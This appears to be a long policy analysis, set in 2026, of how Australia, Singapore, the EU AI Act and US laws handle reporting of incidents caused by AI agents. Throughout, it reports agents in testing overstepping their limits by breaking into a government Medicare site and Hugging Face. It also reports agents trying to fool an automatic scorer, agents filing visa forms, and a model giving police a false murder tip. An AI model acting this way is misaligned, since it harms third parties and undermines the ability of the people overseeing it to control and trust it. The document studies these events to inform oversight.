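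Press reports differ on how firm the new policy is. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia will make immediate reporting mandatory. The recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that it creates no duty and sets no start date. Ministers have announced their intentions, which Parliament would have to turn into law. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, along with a new regulator that could impose large penalties.

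Another recommendation is for officials to explore a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to a company that failed to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing something harmful. A prosecutor would presumably not need to prove that anyone at the company intended a break-in. The need to prove intent is the main obstacle to charging OpenAI under American hacking law. The argument would instead be about what counts as reasonable, and in the Medicare case a court might ask why OpenAI had let an agent without the usual safeguards use the internet with nobody watching in real time. Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the June breach would have broken the proposed laws.

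Prosecution is unlikely under existing law. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a summary of press reports compiled partly by AI. The government, as the affected party, was the obvious one to make a report.

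### Early notice or investigated notice

At a press conference on 15 October, Lehane defended some flexibility over when companies contact governments. He said some governments want a deep analysis first, while others "just want to know as soon as we know" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*).

Early notice leads to more false alarms. Suppose a review flags 1,000 agent runs and only 100 are break-ins. If the company sent a warning after every flag, 900 would be false alarms, and security teams would soon stop reading the warnings. It could instead investigate each case fully and send 100 accurate reports, but by then some recipients' systems would have been vulnerable for weeks.

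Reporting in two stages avoids most of this conflict. The developer sends a short warning as soon as a person has confirmed that an agent got past an access control, then reports what the agent read, changed or copied. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could have sent the first message on about 12 August. The message needed to identify the server, the date and the method, admit that OpenAI did not yet know everything the agent had read, and name someone to call.

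Services Australia closed the site less than six days after the e-mail arrived, even though nobody read the message for a day and a half and a weekend followed. At the same pace, the agency would have closed the site by 18 August, four weeks earlier, if OpenAI had warned it on 12 August. The agency's own testers confirmed the flaw, so they did not need OpenAI to finish its investigation first. During those four weeks, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it without a password. No public evidence shows that anyone did, but OpenAI could not have known that when it chose to wait.

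An early warning would have carried little risk here. If the flaw had proved harmless, Services Australia would have lost a few days of its testers' time and, at worst, taken a statistics site offline unnecessarily. A mistaken warning about a hospital's patient system could do more harm, because shutting down a server might hurt people. Even then, the hospital is better placed than OpenAI to decide whether to shut it down.

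When the deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. Lehane said OpenAI contacts an organisation as soon as it is "confident" that it has identified an incident. Nine days earlier, Kwon had promised to notify people even when OpenAI did not fully understand what had happened. The two statements are compatible if confidence means only being sure that a breach occurred. But a company that decides for itself when it is confident can postpone the deadline, and OpenAI's reason for waiting in August was that it wanted more facts. A dated internal record, such as the one OpenAI's security team had made by 12 August, would be a better starting point because an investigator could check it later.

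Telling the affected party is also different from telling the public. Garrett McDonald, the head of information security at Services Australia, planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Albanese disclosed the breach about two weeks after the e-mail arrived. Secrecy made sense while the vulnerability was open, but less sense after the site closed. OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether it names them. This is considerate towards a private company, but when the affected party is a government, it lets officials hide a failure in their own defences from voters.

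### Singapore's demand

On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later Lehane promised that OpenAI would alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore as soon as it was confident an incident had occurred. He gave no deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one. OpenAI supports writing reporting rules into law, with common international standards and deadlines that each government chooses.

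This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves Singapore with only a promise until it passes a law or signs a contract. OpenAI was still working with Australia on recommendations for a formal reporting protocol.

Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore around the time it opened an office there on 14 October. The agreement covers technical exchanges on testing models, testing standards and incident response. It doesn't give Singapore priority access to unreleased models, and The Straits Times did not report a notification deadline. Singaporean organisations can apply to use Anthropic's latest released models to test their own cybersecurity. This may help them find vulnerabilities before an AI agent does, but it doesn't give them a way to learn that an agent has already broken in.

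### Reporting duties that miss the developer

Like Singapore and Australia, most governments have to deal with models that foreign companies build. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including the European Union, that have no developer of the most advanced models. They found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Duties to report incidents mostly used channels that governments had built for other purposes, and applied to organisations that older rules already covered, such as deployers, online platforms and supervised firms.

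Using an existing reporting channel has advantages because the office already has staff and companies know how to reach it. A bank whose AI system wrongly blocks thousands of payments can report that to its financial supervisor like any other failure, and the supervisor will understand the damage.

A channel of this kind would not have covered the Medicare breach. A cybersecurity rule requiring a system's operator to report intrusions would have put the duty on Services Australia, which didn't know about the intrusion until September. OpenAI knew in August, but as the foreign developer of an unreleased model, it was neither a deployer in Australia nor a supervised firm. To help in such a case, a rule has to cover the developer directly, even when the model is still in training and nobody in the country is a customer.

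Schwab and colleagues also found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. OpenAI's review shows why adding them up matters. A few program files from one statistics site may not reach any sensible threshold for harm, but more than 100 affected organisations point to a widespread problem with how a company tests its agents. Only the developer could see all of these cases.

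Another survey reached a similar result. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but a House of Commons committee listed the lack of mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

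### Proposals for reporting across borders

If each country writes its own rule, a developer that finds 100 breaches in 30 countries will have to look up 30 deadlines, forms and addresses while the security holes are still open. Governments could do much of that work once, in advance, by agreeing on a common form for the first warning and each naming one office that answers at any hour. They could do this without agreeing on penalties or on which models are too dangerous to release. Schwab and colleagues similarly argue that countries can close gaps in their own law before they reach an international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit.

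Diplomatic efforts have so far been broader and slower. On 21 September, Australia, Singapore and more than 20 other countries backed a call by Finland and Norway for control of the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" that would require developers to disclose risks and report incidents. The summit that would adopt it is in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

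The United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models, announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. It could help if one government mistook a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other. But the governments can share only what they know, so the channel doesn't help if the developer has told neither of them. A country in Australia's position would still depend on the US or Chinese government to pass on the warning, unless the developer had to notify it directly.

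## The EU AI Act's division of duties along the supply chain

Unlike Australia, the European Union has a law that makes foreign AI developers report serious incidents. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model or an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Act assigns duties according to a company's role in the supply chain. In July 2026, however, the EU postponed the duties of companies that build or use high-risk AI systems, so for now the duty to report incidents falls almost entirely on model developers.

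### Providers and deployers

The Act uses "provider" for two kinds of company. The provider of a general-purpose model develops a model that can perform many different tasks, or pays someone else to develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider of an AI system does the same with a finished product. In the insurance example, Anthropic is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the claims program, and the insurer is the deployer. A company can have more than one role. OpenAI is the provider of both its GPT models and ChatGPT, a product that runs on them.

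A company's duties also depend on the risk. A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities could lead to large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or a loss of control. The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. An AI system is "high-risk" if it is meant for one of the sensitive purposes the Act lists, such as choosing job applicants, pricing health insurance or ranking emergency patients by urgency, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. A program that corrects the spelling in a hospital's letters isn't high-risk.

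### How a customer can become a provider

A company that only sells or uses an AI system can take on the provider's duties, according to the text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. A hospital could do so in three ways:

- It puts its own brand on another firm's high-risk program.
- Its engineers substantially modify such a program, perhaps by retraining it to rank children as well as adults.
- It adopts an ordinary chatbot, which nobody sold for medical use, to rank emergency patients.

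If the hospital has only changed the brand, a contract can leave the duties with the original provider. A hospital is more likely to be unprepared in the case of the chatbot, because it may not realise it has become a provider. The chatbot's original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the hospital access for testing.

But the original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. One sentence in its standard terms might be enough, so makers of general chatbots have good reason to include it. This exemption is fair to a company that never meant its chatbot for emergency departments, but it leaves the hospital with a provider's duties and no right under Article 25 to the information it needs to carry them out.

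### The one-third guideline

Article 25 covers finished systems. In July 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published separate guidelines for companies that modify a model. Under these guidelines, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only in exceptional circumstances.

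If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, a software firm that modifies it would become a provider if the modification used more than 10^25 operations. Further training on a million hospital letters might use 10^21 operations, one ten-thousandth of the threshold, so the firm would remain a customer. At the speed per chip in the earlier cloud example, a firm with 100 chips would need almost eight years to reach the threshold, and one with 20,000 chips would need about two weeks.

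A company above the threshold has to provide documentation, a summary of training data and a copyright policy only for its own modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. But if the model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

The threshold also depends on whether the modifier knows or can estimate how much computing power the developer used. If not, the guideline sets the threshold for a systemic-risk model at a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. A firm that spent 5 × 10^24 operations modifying the model in this example would therefore become a provider if the developer kept its figure secret, but not if the developer disclosed it.

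A fixed number is easy to apply and spares many small firms legal uncertainty. But computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, because someone can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests with a tiny fraction of that number of operations. The Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could still try to treat a firm below the threshold as a provider, but the firm would cite the guideline in its defence.

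### What each company has to report

The companies have to share information with each other and with two sets of authorities. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems.

| Duty | Who must inform whom | Deadline in the Act | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation of a model (Article 53) | Developer informs downstream providers, and the AI Office on request | None, but the developer must keep it up to date | Since 2 August 2025 |
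| Serious incidents with systemic-risk models (Article 55) | Developer informs the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Serious incidents that a deployer notices (Article 26) | Deployer informs the system's provider first, then the importer or distributor and the national authority | Immediately | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
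| Serious incidents with high-risk systems (Article 73) | The system's provider informs the national authority | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | In practice, from the same two dates |

Downstream providers should be able to learn from Article 53 documentation what the model can and cannot do. They cannot rely on it for prompt notice of a new safeguard or a change in routing, because the Act sets no deadline for telling customers about either.

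The Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Because indirect harm counts, a system's provider isn't exempt from reporting just because a doctor made the final decision. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't cover incidents involving systemic-risk models, which come under Article 55. Two companies could therefore have to report the same event to different authorities.

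"Without undue delay" is vague, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, makes it more precise. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise a first report within these limits, counting from when they learn that their model was involved:

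| Type of harm | First report to the AI Office within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks while the incident remains open, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

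OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August 2026. If the website had belonged to a European agency and the breach had counted as serious, the five-day limit would have required a report by about 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. But the report would have gone to the AI Office. Article 55 does not require a developer to tell the organisation whose systems its model entered, so the agency would still have depended on the AI Office, a national authority or OpenAI for a warning.

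### What the Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk rules. The EU delayed them because the technical standards were late and countries were slow to set up their authorities, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems whose purpose is on the Act's high-risk list, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

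Articles 25 and 26 are among the postponed rules. Article 73 is in a different part of the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems. The EU also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 seems to have no practical effect until those rules apply. Even then, a system already on the market will generally be exempt from the high-risk rules unless its provider significantly changes its design, though systems for public authorities are treated separately. A private hospital that buys a triage program in 2027 could therefore use it for years without the duties in the table applying.

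The EU left other parts of the Act in force. Companies may not use AI to recognise employees' emotions, with limited exceptions, and since August 2026 they have had to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. The newest rule, a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. National authorities and the AI Office enforce it, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

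### One failure at a hospital

Suppose it is late 2028, and all the postponed duties apply to a new program that ranks a hospital's emergency patients. A software firm built the program on a developer's systemic-risk model, which runs on a host's machines. The developer adds a safeguard that blocks questions about poisons, and the host sends blocked requests to an older model, much as AWS said it would with Fable 5. A man arrives after taking too much heart medicine. The safeguard blocks the program's request about him, and the older model underrates the danger. He waits four hours and suffers lasting organ damage.

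The hospital, as the deployer, is likely to notice first. It must tell the software firm immediately and then the national authority. If it has reason to think the program still endangers patients, it must also stop using it. The hospital doesn't have to work out which model answered.

The software firm is the provider of the high-risk system, and the Act holds it responsible for the program's compliance, including parts it bought from others. Under *Article 73*, the firm must report the injury as soon as it establishes a link to the program, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days at the latest. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*. The program may also be a medical device, in which case the firm reports the injury under medical-device law, and Article 73 adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental-rights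 law.

The developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but it may not know that one has happened. It can't see prompts on the host's machines, and neither Article 26 nor Article 73 requires the hospital or the software firm to tell it. Signatories of the Code promise to make it easy for downstream companies to report incidents. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for downstream providers. Neither measure obliges the software firm to report incidents.

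The host may have the best evidence, because its logs record that the older model answered, but the Act gives hosts no role of their own. This host is not the model's provider, because the developer sells the model under its own name, and it is not the deployer, because it doesn't use the program. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, also leaves hosts out of the key parties, listing model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. A host becomes a provider if it sells its own models, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do, but that doesn't give it a provider's duties for other companies' models.

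Article 25 does affect the host as a supplier of services, because the provider of a high-risk system and each of its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added AI models to the supplies this rule covers, so a developer that supplies the software firm directly must make such an agreement too.

The companies still choose the terms. A good agreement would require the host to warn the software firm before switching to another model and to hand over logs within a day of an incident. A poor one might promise only general documentation on request, leaving the firm to spend its 15 days looking for a fault in its own code. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for some of these contracts. A small firm that buys access on a host's standard terms will probably struggle to negotiate better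 ones.

The Act also doesn't decide who compensates the patient. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The patient would still have to show that the program was defective and that the defect caused his injury. The software firm might then try to recover the money from the developer or the host, but its contracts could limit how much it gets.

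If the same failure had happened in December 2026, the AI Act would not have required the hospital or the software firm to report it. The Act would have required the developer to report it, but only if someone had told the developer about the injury.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their developers since 2 August 2026. The Commission normally starts by demanding documents under Article 91 of the Act. If the documents are insufficient, it can test the model under Article 92, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

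A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €10 million could owe more than a year's revenue. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

These powers apply to developers, not to hosts that only run another company's model. To take a model off the market, the Commission would require the developer to withdraw it, and the developer would have to ask each host to cut off access, as Anthropic asked AWS to do in June.

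The AI Office sent its first requests in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler or 29 August according to Mondaq. Mätzler's date is more likely, because his firm represents developers in dealings with the AI Office. Mondaq's date may come from an online announcement of the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) dates to around the weekend of 29 August.

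The requests went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright as well as safety. The AI Office asked developers of the most advanced models how they secure them, which outside experts test them, and how they monitor them after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

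Diário de Notícias reported in *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* that all the companies answered the August questions about safety. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

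Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked a full picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. The Commission therefore can't assume that a developer broke the rules whenever a report is missing, and may need the companies' internal records to find out.

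Virkkunen described the requests as the first step and said an investigation could follow. Some press reports call these steps an investigation. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fine, formal evaluation or restriction of a model under these powers.

American law can also obstruct the Commission. The New Indian Express article *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that it took months for the EU to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US export order, and that an unnamed EU official admitted this could happen again. If the US issued a similar order now and the Commission formally demanded access, Anthropic might have to choose between a European fine and an American prosecution.

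### Disputes over the Act's reach

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no authority over the summer's break-ins, since they all happened during tests. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico replied that the Act does not apply during testing, but does once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

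The Commission's interpretation makes practical sense, because if the exemption covered every test, a developer could avoid the Act by never releasing its most dangerous model. The Act's wording supports this interpretation less well, since the exemption depends on whether the model is on the market, not on whether it stayed in its sandbox. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model, but a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The Commission should find it easier to apply the Act to Sol, if OpenAI was already offering it in Europe in July. To apply the Act to the research model, the Commission might need a court to accept its broader interpretation.

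Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, and three other lawmakers see a gap in the law here. They also object that the EU shelved separate AI liability rules that would have made it easier to hold developers responsible for harm. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that if a model hacks a website after its developer has sold it, "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible. The revised product liability rules don't fully resolve this, because they help injured individuals but not a company whose website an agent has broken into.

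Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, calls the rules "fully fit for purpose". He says they have already made developers hand over information, though he declined to say what. Pandit partly agrees, because the Act requires developers to deal with safety risks before a model reaches the market, and other EU laws cover cybersecurity and data protection.

Enforcement is a more immediate problem. The AI Office has about 125 staff, which Benifei and Pandit consider too few. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. A larger staff would help with that, but even then the office could hardly detect a break-in that the developer had missed.

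The Act's treatment of hosts has drawn less criticism, though CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's fixed roles. That is a reasonable argument for leaving details to contracts. AWS operates Claude on Bedrock, while Anthropic operates it on Microsoft's Foundry, so a single list of duties for "the host" would suit one arrangement and not the other. But the companies that most need the host's logs often have the least power to negotiate for them. The EU could meet both concerns by requiring whoever runs a model for a high-risk system to tell customers when a different model starts answering their requests, and to keep the relevant logs after an incident.

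## State laws and the White House task force in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. As CNA explained in September 2026, no federal law generally requires a developer to disclose dangerous behaviour by its model that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. California and New York have passed reporting laws. The federal government has relied on a voluntary accord with six companies and on a White House task force. In October, the task force's leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate late reports.

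The task force is called the Super Intelligence Force, after President Trump's preferred term for AI. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term. CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tested Fable 5's safeguards, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order imposes no requirements on private companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

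### What California and New York require

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, recommended in June 2025 that governments collect reports of harm from AI systems already in use, because even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent every serious accident. In September, Newsom signed SB 53, which includes a reporting duty. New York's RAISE Act followed in December.

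| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; fines apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million | Mainly developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million |
| What they must report | "Critical safety incidents" | Broadly similar incidents |
| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services |
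| How fast | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has taken up a similar measure, SB 315. Lawmakers there and in New York were already considering bills that combined published safety protocols with annual third-party audits when Bommasani and colleagues wrote.

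California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" comes about, which means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
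- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Most of the break-ins of 2026 would probably fall outside this definition. Nobody is known to have died or been injured when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face or the Australian Medicare site. The Hugging Face attack might count under the deception clause, since METR found that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and the test was about hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that fooling a scorer did not make a catastrophe more likely. The clause hardly fits the Medicare breach, so New York's shorter deadline would not have helped Australia even if it had been in force and binding on OpenAI.

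Neither law requires evaluators or hosts to report. Irregular, the contractor whose faulty test environment led several developers' models into real companies' systems, would not have had to report that to California, nor would AWS have had to report a jailbreak it found in Claude. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can have duties under these laws as developers, but only for models they train themselves. California's emergency office must accept reports from the public, so an evaluator could volunteer one unless its contract with the developer forbade it.

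As under the EU's AI Act, a developer does not have to send its report to the organisation its model entered. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and want governments to be able to revise them as they learn more. The incidents of 2026 give both states a reason to add unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems to the incidents that developers must report, whether or not anyone is hurt.

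### The accord of 29 September

On the day he issued the naming order, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. It has four layers of oversight, as Arnold & Porter summarise them:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and prevent it from entering other systems in unintended ways.
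2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own check of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

A second team required to check the controls might have made OpenAI act sooner on the May 2026 warnings. But under this arrangement, all reports go to people higher up in the company. Arnold & Porter's summary describes no layer that reports to the government or to an affected party.

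Amazon and Microsoft, which host many other developers' models, are not among the signatories. Under the accord, every company "training and deploying frontier models" should adopt the four layers. That would apply to the models Amazon and Microsoft train, but it is doubtful whether it would apply to the models they only host.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". A signatory that never appoints an outside auditor breaks no law by that alone, but it could break the law by misleading people about it. If it tells customers that independent auditors check its test environments when it has hired none, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could sue it for deception. If the company's shares trade publicly and the false claim matters to investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission could act too. Arnold & Porter add that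 buyers may write the four layers into their contracts, and that courts may come to treat them as the ordinary standard of care. A company that never signed the accord could then be held to them.

### The warning to developers

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who heads the FTC; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the risk assessment of Anthropic in March. In October the four warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

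Stan describes the task force's first case as an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete applications for temporary visas through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. A Turkish report, TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, dates the warning to 10 October and links it to a different disclosure. It says Anthropic had revealed a few days earlier that one of its models gave Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and that the company had taken more than two months to tell them. A complaint about delay fits the Philadelphia case well, but both incidents may have contributed to the warning.

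Clayton discussed the visa applications on television on 17 October. He said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and prevent it from happening again. He also spoke about AI products that hack websites, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Sending an incomplete form through a public website does not necessarily involve hacking, so his principle would have to be broader than he stated it to cover the visa case.

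The other evidence is against TRT Haber's description of the October warning as the first binding message to the industry. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that a White House account of the task force's first formal meeting, on 15 October, mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules. Two days later Clayton used the visa case to explain why the task force was considering mandatory reporting, which would be unnecessary if the warning had already made reporting mandatory. Officials can't create a general legal duty by issuing a statement. They need a statute, a rule made under one, or an order addressed to a particular company.

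Companies still have reason to obey. Ferguson's FTC can sue them, Michael's department can stop buying from them, and the Commerce Department showed in June that it could use an export order to take a model offline. Existing laws also require public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks, but none of these reporting duties would clearly have covered 20 unfinished visa forms.

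The task force assigned Michael to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This is awkward for Anthropic, which would be sending evidence of its models' faults to the official who made the case for the supply chain designation that the company is still fighting in court. Michael might handle such reports fairly, but a developer's lawyers would want to know in advance whether the Pentagon could use them in a purchasing decision or a lawsuit. No public account of the system covers this.

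On 16 October, the Commerce Department's standards institute, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test agents. The agencies also proposed a definition of the "control incidents" that developers should watch for. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these are incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. A near miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

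This definition doesn't require an injury, so the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches would both qualify. It excludes cases where an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, because the agencies consider the agent to be following instructions. In the earlier example of a fraudster who hides a command in an insurance claim, the insurer's loss would not count as a control incident. California's law and the federal practices cover quite different events, and only California's narrower definition is binding.

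### The November recommendation on liability

The task force met again on 12 November and recommended that agencies relax enforcement for at least 12 months to encourage companies to report. Accounts differ on which companies this would protect.

Bloomberg relied on an unnamed official because the meeting was closed to the public. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic article based on Bloomberg's report, describes the aim as getting AI companies to report serious security incidents, and contrasts this with the threats of October. Other accounts describe relief for the victims of attacks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing a newsletter from the think tank CSIS, reports that the task force recommended flexibility for companies affected by AI-driven attacks if they report voluntarily and in good faith. Geller's *White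 House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* similarly refers to companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* summarises a statement in which an administration spokesperson discussed legal protection for critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, separately from reporting standards for AI developers.

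The second reading is more likely. Geller quotes the task force's reasoning that organisations whose protections were reasonable a short time ago now face a different level of risk. That argument is about victims, and it makes little sense as a reason to excuse a developer whose own agent did the damage.

Suppose a developer's AI agent breaks into a regional bank and copies customer files. If the relief covers only victims, the bank could report the breach and its regulator would hold off on punishing it for weak security, but the FTC could still pursue the developer. If the relief also covers AI companies, the developer could get the same treatment by coming forward. The scope of the relief therefore affects how willing each party is to come forward first.

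In either version, the recommendation is addressed to agencies and gives companies no right they could rely on in court. Each agency decides whether to follow it, and none of these accounts names one that has. The recommendation also can't stop the bank's customers from suing or a state's attorney general from enforcing state law. Only Congress could protect companies that broadly. It passed a similar law in 2015, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which protects companies that monitor their networks and exchange information about threats, but was due to expire in December 2026.

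The task force has 120 days from its October meeting, until about 12 February 2027, to recommend how the government should handle AI. On 4 November Michael promised a list "in the next week or two" of all the laws that already apply to AI developers, according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He argued that without such a framework Congress might pass something that "could kill the industry".

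### Overlapping authorities

Several parts of the federal government now have some responsibility for AI models, and most of them can act only in particular circumstances.

| Authority | Its part in overseeing AI models | Its power to stop a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
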